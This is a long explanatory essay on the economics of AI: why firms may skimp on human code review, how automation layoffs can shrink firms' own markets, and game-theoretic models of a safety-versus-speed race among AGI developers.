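The company can see whether the final code is correct but not how carefully the reviewer checked it, so it pays a bonus for each correct change. Suppose the AI makes an error with probability p, and a careful check catches every error but takes effort the reviewer values at £2. A reviewer who checks always gets the bonus, while one who approves everything unread gets it with probability 1 − p. Checking therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by p times the bonus, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least £2 divided by p.

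Now suppose an error that gets through costs the company £5,000.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per change | Average loss per change without checks | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £20 | £500 | Pay for checks |
| 1% | £200 | £50 | Skip the checks |
| 0.1% | £2,000 | £5 | Skip the checks |

At an error rate of 1%, £2 of effort would prevent an average loss of £50, but the company would have to pay £200 to get it. So it skips the checks and loses £50 per change on average, whereas the cruder AI cost it £20 per change with every error caught. Knowledge at Wharton notes that a rational manager might therefore prefer a less reliable system. In this example, that preference disappears once errors are rare enough, because at an error rate of 0.1% the company loses only £5 per change. But if customers bore most of the £5,000 cost of an error, the company would have even less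 reason to pay for checks.

Yin and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on the accuracy of the final work avoids the problem, though the required pay may rise more slowly under some schemes than others. They assume that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fining a reviewer for a missed error. Their remedy is to plant errors and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of changes contain a planted error, a bonus of £40 makes checking worthwhile, and the company pays an average of £2 per change however good the AI is. They designed this scheme for people who label data. In software, somebody would have to write convincing faults and make sure that none reached the product.

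A field experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* supports the idea that better AI can make people less careful. Recruiters who received better AI recommendations judged job applications less accurately than those who received worse ones. The recruiters with worse recommendations spent more time on each CV and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

The evidence from code review is less clear. At the company with the 2× mandate, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first human review to a decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. Reviewers do not seem to trust AI-written code more than other code when they read it. The decline at He's company seems to result more from volume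 and the decision to route changes around human reviewers than from the mechanism in Bastani and Cachon's model.

### Can tests and AI reviewers take over?

Some of this matters less if people no longer need to read the code. An automated test runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results in the same way, however many changes are made that day. AI reviewers can also keep pace with AI authors. He's company used AI to review most of its pull requests, and the share of reverts did not rise.

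*Not All Agents Are Equal*, a 2026 study of five coding agents, also found that their pull requests in popular projects contained warning signs of security problems no more often than human ones, and needed no more follow-up work per line. The odds of a revert ranged from 0.50 to 1.31 times those for human pull requests, depending on the agent, so the choice of tool may matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote the code. But people may have given the agents easier, well-defined tasks. Human reviewers also examined many of the changes, so the results do not show that a project could do without human review.

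AI review has not yet solved the problem of code volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, all but 1% of whom had experience of AI review. Its results did not support the claim that AI review eliminates the difficulties AI-written code creates.

Using several AI reviewers may also add less protection than expected, because they can miss the same problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides the best available comparison, though it covers reviews of scientific papers, not code. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. Scientists judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct, so the AI was useful alongside people but a poorer substitute for them. Similarly, if an AI misunderstands a request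 and writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

### What a company would lose by keeping human review

The studies do not measure how much business a company would lose to rivals by reading all its code. Some companies do press their employees to use AI. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. But managers made these decisions, and they don't show that competitors would have driven a more cautious company out of business.

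The loss may be smaller than the figures for coding activity suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Total use of new apps did not increase, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers can't say whether the extra apps were poor or customers hadn't found them. Either way, a company that released fewer changes and read them properly might not have lost many customers.

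The company with the 2× mandate could have seen from its own records that human review was declining, but its chosen measure counted merged pull requests without recording whether anyone had read them. He et al. recommend that companies pair any output target with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

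## Layoffs that shrink the firms' own market

When a company replaces workers with AI, those workers spend less, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* traces the worry about this lost spending to John Maynard Keynes. A firm lowers its costs by cutting its wage bill, but workers spend their wages, so if every firm does it, total spending falls.

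In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas build a model of this worry. The firms in the model replace more workers than is good for them, even though they all know what will happen.

### What one firm counts and what it leaves out

The model has an industry of N equal firms, each with the same number of tasks. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's own products. Each displaced worker therefore takes this much spending out of the industry:

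ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with an AI that costs 30% of the wage, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, values they chose as an example and did not estimate from data. If the wage is £100, automating a task saves the firm £70. The displaced worker recovers £30, so is £70 worse off, and cuts spending on the industry's products by half of that loss, or £35.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to automate. When a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, automating the next one costs kα, where k measures the friction. Here k equals the wage of £100, so the task at the halfway point costs £50 to automate.

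Now suppose there are five firms. One of them automates a task and saves £70. Its former worker used to buy from all five, so each firm loses a fifth of the £35, or £7. The firm that made the decision counts its own £7 and ignores the £28 that its rivals lose. It keeps automating until the next conversion costs as much as it gains, which is when kα = s − ℓ/N. Its private choice is therefore

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

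With five firms this is (70 − 7)/100, or 63% of tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole £35, because every pound of it comes out of their joint revenue. They would stop at the cooperative optimum:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

This is (70 − 35)/100, or 35%. The difference between the two, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss it causes.

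| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit, averaged over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, deciding together | 35% | £6.10 |
| Two | 52.5% | £4.60 |
| Five | 63% | £2.20 |
| Very many | 70% | £0 |

In the last row, each firm saves £49 per task on average, spends £24.50 on conversion and loses £24.50 in sales, so its net gain is zero. The gain is exactly zero only because ℓ is half of s in this example. If ℓ were larger, the firms would end up poorer than before they had AI.

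Workers lose much more than owners do. With five firms acting separately, the average income per original job falls from £100 to about £56, compared with about £76 at the cooperative optimum, which is best only for the owners. By the model's formula, a planner who gave a pound of workers' income at least half the weight of a pound of profit would automate nothing. This severe result is largely due to the basic model's assumption that AI produces exactly as much as the person it replaces. Customers get no more goods than before, so little offsets the lost wages.

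### Why foresight does not help

In the model, a firm's most profitable level of automation does not depend on what its rivals do. Their automation lowers the firm's revenue, but by the same amount whatever the firm itself decides. With five firms, automating 63% of tasks is therefore a dominant strategy.

If all five firms have agreed to stop at 35% and one secretly goes on to 63%, its gain rises from £6.10 per task to about £10, while the others' gains fall to £4.20 each. If all five are at 63% and one returns to 35% out of concern for the industry, its gain of £2.20 per task becomes a loss of £1.70. Restraint costs the firm £3.90 per task in both cases, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

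The dilemma is starker without friction. Suppose a task costs £100 in wages or £60 with AI, and laid-off workers used to spend all their income in the industry and recover none of it. Automating a task saves a firm £40 but removes £100 of demand, shared equally among the firms. With two firms, each would bear £50 of that loss, which is more than the saving, so neither automates. With three, each bears about £33, which is less than the saving, so all of them automate every task. Each firm then ends up £60 per task worse off than if none had automated.

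*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) uses different assumptions and describes a different game. Firms choose between using AI to replace workers and using it to make them more productive, and the more profitable choice depends on how much spending other firms' payrolls support. Either choice can then become self-fulfilling, as in the stag hunt.

### What better AI changes

Falk and Tsoukalas say that "better" AI makes the problem worse, but this depends on what improves. If AI only becomes cheaper, say £20 per task instead of £30, five firms automate 73% of tasks and the cooperative optimum rises to 45%, so the gap stays at 28 percentage points.

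The gap widens when AI produces more per task than a person does. Suppose five firms share £1,000 of spending equally and one raises its output by 10%. In the model, that firm would then take about £216 instead of £200, and its rivals would lose the difference. Every firm automates further to win this extra revenue. Once all five have raised their output, each is back at £200, because customers have no more money than before. The trading firms that bought faster links likewise lost their advantage once their rivals had bought them too.

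Customers do benefit, because prices fall and their £1,000 buys more goods. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up money incomes, understates this benefit. Their result is about firms' incentives, and they do not claim that more productive AI makes society poorer overall.

### Five remedies and a tax

Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy by whether it leads firms acting in their own interest to choose the cooperative optimum. The table applies their formulas to the five-firm example.

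| Policy | Share automated | Cooperative optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles recovered income to 60% | 66% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of profits | 61% | 35% |
| Four of the five firms act together | 42% (the fifth firm: 63%) | 35% |
| Tax of £28 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining raises η, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 16. The gap would close if displaced workers recovered their whole wage, and firms would automate too little if those workers moved to better-paid jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas reject retraining as a complete answer because displaced workers have historically had large, lasting earnings losses.

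A basic income, as they define it, goes equally to people with and without jobs. It adds the same amount to spending however many tasks a firm automates, so it doesn't change which level of automation is most profitable for the firm. A tax on profits doesn't change this either, because the decision that earns the most before a 30% tax also earns the most after it.

Profit-sharing returns some money to customers, but the effect is weak. Even if the five firms gave their workers all their profits, they would still automate 58% of tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because only 10p of each pound it shared would come back to it as sales.

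The fifth remedy is bargaining. Severance pay negotiated by a firm and its staff makes automation more expensive, but the staff have no reason to bargain on behalf of rival firms, which bear most of the lost sales. An agreement between firms would have to include all of them, but each would gain by breaking it, and none can easily check how much the others have automated.

A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) charges each firm for the £28 of sales that its decision takes from the other four. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others. With the tax, the firm's gain from automating a task, before conversion costs, is £70 − £28 − £7 = £35, so it stops automating at 35%.

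Firms would pay £9.80 per task on average in tax, which is more than they would gain from automating less. They would be worse off than without the tax unless the government returned much of the revenue, so a firm could accept the whole model and still oppose the tax. The government would also have to decide what counts as an automated task, and a country that acted alone might drive the automation abroad.

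Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, disputes the paper's conclusion about it in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He argues that the paper assumes this conclusion by treating the payment as a constant. People with a guaranteed income could afford to retrain or wait for a better job, he says, and that would raise η. Falk and Tsoukalas warn that their result is not a verdict on every design of basic income.

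Santens's criticism of the definition is fair, but he has less evidence for the effect on η. He cites a study of Alaska's annual payment to residents, which found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. That does not show that laid-off workers recovered more of their wages. Santens also wants to tax automation, so he differs from Falk and Tsoukalas mainly over the purpose of the tax, which they would use to slow automation and he would use to fund the income.

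### How large is the lost demand?

The gap depends on ℓ, which is large here because the example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that dismissed them. Few industries take up close to half of a household's budget. If workers spent 2% of their income on those products, ℓ would fall from £35 to £1.40. An industry with very many firms would still automate 70% of tasks, but the cooperative optimum would be 68.6%, so the firms would gain almost nothing from an agreement.

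The rest of the lost spending would have gone to landlords, supermarkets and other businesses, so Falk and Tsoukalas say that a model of one industry understates the harm. They are right that the damage spreads, but a model that includes all of it has to cover the whole economy, where several forces that a single-industry model can leave out might replace the lost spending.

One such force is spending by owners. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, which is reasonable for one industry but not for a whole economy. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a similar story of AI layoffs and falling demand. Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research replied, according to Finviz, that production generates income, and that whoever receives this income is likely to spend it. Falk and Tsoukalas address this objection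 in an extension that varies how much of their profits owners spend in the industry. If owners spent half, the five firms would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%, and the gap would close completely only if owners spent everything.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models a whole economy in which owners save more of their income than workers do. Automation moves income from workers to owners, so consumer spending falls. Firms then expect weak sales and invest less, and output can drop even though productivity has risen. This is the same external cost that Falk and Tsoukalas describe, but here a central bank can respond to it. If the bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more because the growth in output outweighs their smaller share of it.

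In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a central bank may struggle to maintain full employment. At first, this requires wages to fall relative to prices. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so prices have to rise, and the central bank must tolerate inflation. Later, weak consumption may call for interest rates below zero, which a central bank cannot easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour to help the central bank. They do not predict a slump or call it the most likely outcome.

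A subsidy would also work in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, although they did not test one. Paying a firm £28 for every task a person does reduces the saving from automating it by £28, just as their tax does. Their claim that only a tax can fix the problem is therefore true only among the remedies they compared.

Lower prices could also create jobs. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that when automation makes a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that producing it takes more workers than before. This cannot happen in Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, because total industry spending depends on workers' incomes and not on prices.

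The remaining uncertainty is how quickly people find new work. According to the Carnegie Endowment, experts on AI and jobs are divided over both how strong job creation will be and how soon AI can do many tasks reliably. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI costs 70% of a human wage. In the simulation, 94% of dismissed workers found another job at some point, which suggests a high η. But human employment still fell by 12.2 workers in an economy that began with 250 positions. Even with dismissals banned, it fell by 5.0, because AI filled vacancies that people would otherwise have taken. A measure of η that followed only laid-off workers would miss the people who were not hired for those vacancies.

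### What the labour market shows

Falk and Tsoukalas's model depends on many firms replacing workers at once. In February 2026 Block, a financial technology company, laid off nearly half its staff. Its co-founder, Jack Dorsey, cited AI and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Sahm replied in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026) that Block is not representative of the tens of millions of American businesses, and that Dorsey had other options.

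Companies may also exaggerate AI's role in their layoffs. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, observed that many of them only expect AI to take over the work. "They're just hoping", he said in AI Central's *Much Ado About... What, Precisely?*, and he thinks they mention AI because investors want to hear it. Block's share price rose after its announcement, which gives other chief executives a reason to describe ordinary cuts the same way.

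Payroll records are better evidence than announcements. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used data from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", describes a gap for one group of workers, not a general wave of layoffs.

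AI may not explain all of that gap. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, calls the timing surprising, because AI models could do very little in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. It lists rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work as other possible causes. In *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*, Casilli rejects the conclusion about young workers from the 2025 version of the study.

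*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* cites a Harvard study which found that the number of early-career employees at firms that adopted AI fell by 7.7% in six quarters from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. This is consistent with the payroll data. If the fall comes mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners, the people losing income are largely those who were never hired, as in the simulation that banned dismissals.

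Only 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. Firms that use AI have not necessarily replaced workers with it.

None of this evidence tests the demand channel, the step in which displaced workers buy less and other firms lose sales. The closest results, from two 2026 studies that Fornaro and Wolf cite, concern the step before it. One study found that AI leads firms to replace workers with capital, and the other found that it lowers the share of income that goes to labour. Neither shows that total spending fell.

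Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached the necessary scale, and say they have found a vulnerability, not a crisis. They propose looking first at customer support, software services and banks' back offices, where automation is already under way. But dismissed support agents and bank clerks spend very little on those industries' products, so their employers' profits could rise while the shops and landlords they used to pay lost income.

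## The race between AI developers in formal models

The firms in Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs shrink their own market, but they stay in business. In a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, the harm could also destroy the firm that causes it. Self-interest should make such a firm careful, and several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when it doesn't. The probabilities of disaster in these models are assumptions, so the models can be used to study how an incentive works, but not to estimate how dangerous the real race is.

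### How skipping safety wins a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

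A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams is twice the advantage a team gets by dropping all its precautions.

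Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it has also added ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

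s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60% of the time. A team's own caution benefits it only if it wins, and with five teams it usually loses.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to μ = 2 and gives the probability of disaster.

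| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

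If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but its safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads the second team by 0.3 at full enmity. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would overtake it by going just below 0.2, because it would prefer a 20% chance of success to a hated rival's victory. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, at which point the second team could not overtake it even by dropping all precautions. The winner of a closer race therefore takes fewer precautions.

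Emery-Xu qualifies this result in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut safety drastically, or that they are far apart and compete less. In Emery-Xu's model, public information is less risky than private information except when a small lead almost settles who wins. Public information is also less risky in some cases of the 2013 model. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when both teams know each other's capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own. Secrecy between developers is therefore not a dependable safety measure, and it makes agreements harder to reach.

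In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have few reasons for caution. They cannot decline to compete, and when enmity between teams is at its maximum, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing the race.

### Speed and safety from one budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but lowers the probability of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm regardless of which one caused it.

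They first hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Total spending on speed rises and spending on safety falls, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. The danger increases even though the amount of money stays the same, whereas the usual worry is that competition is dangerous because it attracts more money.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, even for the winner, but the firms still race. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the policy school where she works, Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out would still suffer any catastrophe a rival caused, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

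Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first and nothing to the others, that doom is worth −300 to every firm, and that the probability of doom is 30%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, while each of the others expects −90. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather do it itself.

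This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. They may be sincere, because they could expect the race to leave them worse off whoever wins, and a rule that slowed everyone would free them from it. But a firm that wants rules because they would burden smaller rivals would behave the same way, and the model can't be used to tell the two motives apart.

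The model has several consequences for policy:

- Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms it also lowers the risk of doom, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but above the critical size it raises the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry and do harm in a concentrated one.
- Unlike in a simple prisoner's dilemma, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.
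- A public project that puts safety before speed can make private firms more cautious.
- Mergers can reduce the risk in some conditions, although customers would normally lose from having fewer competitors.

Whether more firms mean more danger depends on how a model represents the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. All players end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. Going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but adding more players reduces the recklessness. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 model, so the two results come from different assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought. A regulator who wanted to block or encourage mergers on safety grounds would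 need to know which assumptions fit the industry.

### When players copy whatever pays

Both of these models assume that developers calculate the best choice. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that they imitate one another. In a population of 100, players meet in pairs, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well, with some errors and random experiments. More successful strategies therefore tend to spread, which is a simple form of selection pressure.

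A safe player moves at speed 1. An unsafe player skips precautions and moves at a speed s above 1, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has. When the end of the race is near, the final prize far outweighs anything the players earn on the way. The table uses s = 1.5 and gives the expected payoff per round as a share of what a safe player would get by winning alone.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
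|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0 |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But safety spreads through the population only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. This second threshold comes from comparing average payoffs when a player is equally likely to meet either type. A safe player averages half of 0.50, and an unsafe player averages half of (1 − p)s plus half of (1 − p)s/2. These averages are equal when p is 78%.

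When the risk is between 33% and 78%, all the players would be better off if they all acted safely, but imitation leads most of them to act unsafely. In the simulation, an average of 81% of the population ignored safety at a risk of 75%, but almost nobody did at 90%. With more teams in each race, unsafe behaviour spreads over a wider range of risks, because there is more chance that at least one team will be unsafe and win.

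Han and colleagues also included players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it fails in a short race, where the ground lost in the first round decides the winner. In a long race, where the rewards along the way matter more than the distant prize, the strategy helps keep development safe even if monitoring is poor. Han and colleagues conclude that talk of AGI being close may itself make developers less careful.

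They also warn about over-regulation. In the first row of the table, two unsafe players get 0.60 each and two safe players get 0.50 each, so a rule that enforced safety would make both worse off. But they count only the developers' payoffs. An AI disaster would probably also harm people outside the race, and if that harm were counted, enforcing safety would be worthwhile at a lower level of risk.

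### How people played the race

The models predict what calculating or imitating players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs, and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy.

In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the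 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had recorded in advance their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe moves was 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, it was 64%.

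The rules may partly explain why the level of risk made so little difference. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie, and each gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against an opponent who always plays Safe, wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this player has only a 10% chance of losing the winnings and can expect about 99 points. Giving the whole prize for a tiny lead encourages players to take small risks, which their opponents then have to match.

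Players seemed to match their opponents' moves. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern tended to reverse. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they acknowledge that the analysis does not establish cause and effect.

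Two Unsafe players also earned 2 points each per round, compared with 1 each for two Safe players, so both benefited from racing until the risk took effect. Only the winner bore that risk. Because no player's recklessness could harm a rival or the public, the experiment tests how people respond to a competitor but not how they weigh a shared catastrophe.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared the results with an evolutionary model like the one from 2019. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with language models, reports that with strong imitation the evolutionary model predicts Unsafe play 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time as the maximum risk rises. People's choices were much less extreme. To match them more closely, the researchers had to make imitation very weak and random changes of strategy more common, so selection explains little of the behaviour.

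In the follow-up, the language model Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the game was about technology. When the researchers changed the story but kept the rules, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time, so for that model at least, the description of the race affected its choices more than the payoffs did.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a race is unavoidable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that any government which took AGI seriously enough to worry about safety would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake, and that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. He concluded that an agreement to hold back would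 be very unstable, because "breakout", a sudden dash to finish first, would be too easy and too tempting.

A blog post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes this argument and replies that it leaves out what happens to a winner that loses control of its AI. Take two developers, and let a pause by both be worth 0. Winning the race with a safe AI is worth W, losing to a safe AI is worth L, and doom is worth D to both, where D is negative. Whoever builds first causes doom with probability p. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The payoffs to one developer are:

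- both pause: 0
- it builds and the other pauses: (1 − p)W + pD
- both build: (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- it pauses and the other builds: (1 − p)L + pD

With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, this gives:

| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses, the other builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, a developer prefers to build if the other pauses (a payoff of 0.50 against 0) and also if the other builds (−0.45 against −1.40). Building is the dominant strategy, but both developers would rather pause together than race, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone has a negative payoff, so a developer that is sure the other will pause also prefers to pause, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

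The change comes when building alone is worth exactly as much as a joint pause:

(1 − p)W + pD = 0, so p = W/(W + |D|)

With these numbers the threshold is 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%. It reaches 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good, so a commentator quoted in the post was wrong to say that an agreement makes sense only when the probability of doom is well above 50%. The post adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both given probabilities of at least 10%, so by their own estimates they could be in a stag hunt.

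The formula does not include L, the value of losing. However bad losing would be, fear of it alone can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that trusts its rival to pause does not expect to lose.

Others have disputed the prisoner's dilemma model on different grounds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same game between two countries but disputes its payoffs, arguing that people overestimate what the winner would gain and forget that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Grace (2023), in *Moving too fast*, points out that one developer's safety work may benefit everyone and that each extra developer who speeds up may add to the danger. If so, a self-interested developer's best choice could be to go slowly.

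The numbers above assume that the risk is 20% whether one developer builds or two. If a race leaves less time for testing and pushes the risk above about 29%, a developer does better by staying out even when its rival is building, since its expected loss from joining would then exceed 2.60. But if a second developer adds little risk, joining a race already under way is the better choice at any probability of doom below 100%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason this way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

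Restraint out of self-interest also has some precedent. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions the argument that countries have rarely used biological weapons, despite a treaty with weak provisions, partly because they might infect their own side.

### Why a race can continue in a stag hunt

The blog post shows that an agreement can hold without penalties once each side is sure that the other will comply, but not that they will reach one. In the example, a developer should pause only if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is at least (1 − p)/(9p), where p is the risk of doom. At a 20% risk, this is 44%. At 12%, just above the threshold, it is 81%, so a developer that is 75% sure its rival will pause would still build.

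Lowering the value of losing from −1 to −5 leaves the threshold between the two games at 10%, but at a 20% risk it raises how sure the developer needs to be of its rival from 44% to 71%. Aschenbrenner's point about falling permanently behind is therefore a good reason to expect mistrust, even if it doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

In the simulation by Han and colleagues, being safe is the best response to a safe opponent when the disaster risk is 75%, so the payoffs in the table already make the short race a stag hunt. Imitation still led four-fifths of the players to ignore safety, because an unsafe player stands to lose less if it is wrong about its opponent.

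Developers may also disagree about p, the probability of doom. Suppose A puts it at 20% and B at 5%. B will build regardless of what A does. A would join a pause, but it can predict B's decision, and by its own estimate it loses 1.80 by racing and 2.60 by standing aside. Both therefore build, although only B is in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring B about A's intentions would not change B's decision. Someone would have to convince B that the danger is greater, or penalise it for building.

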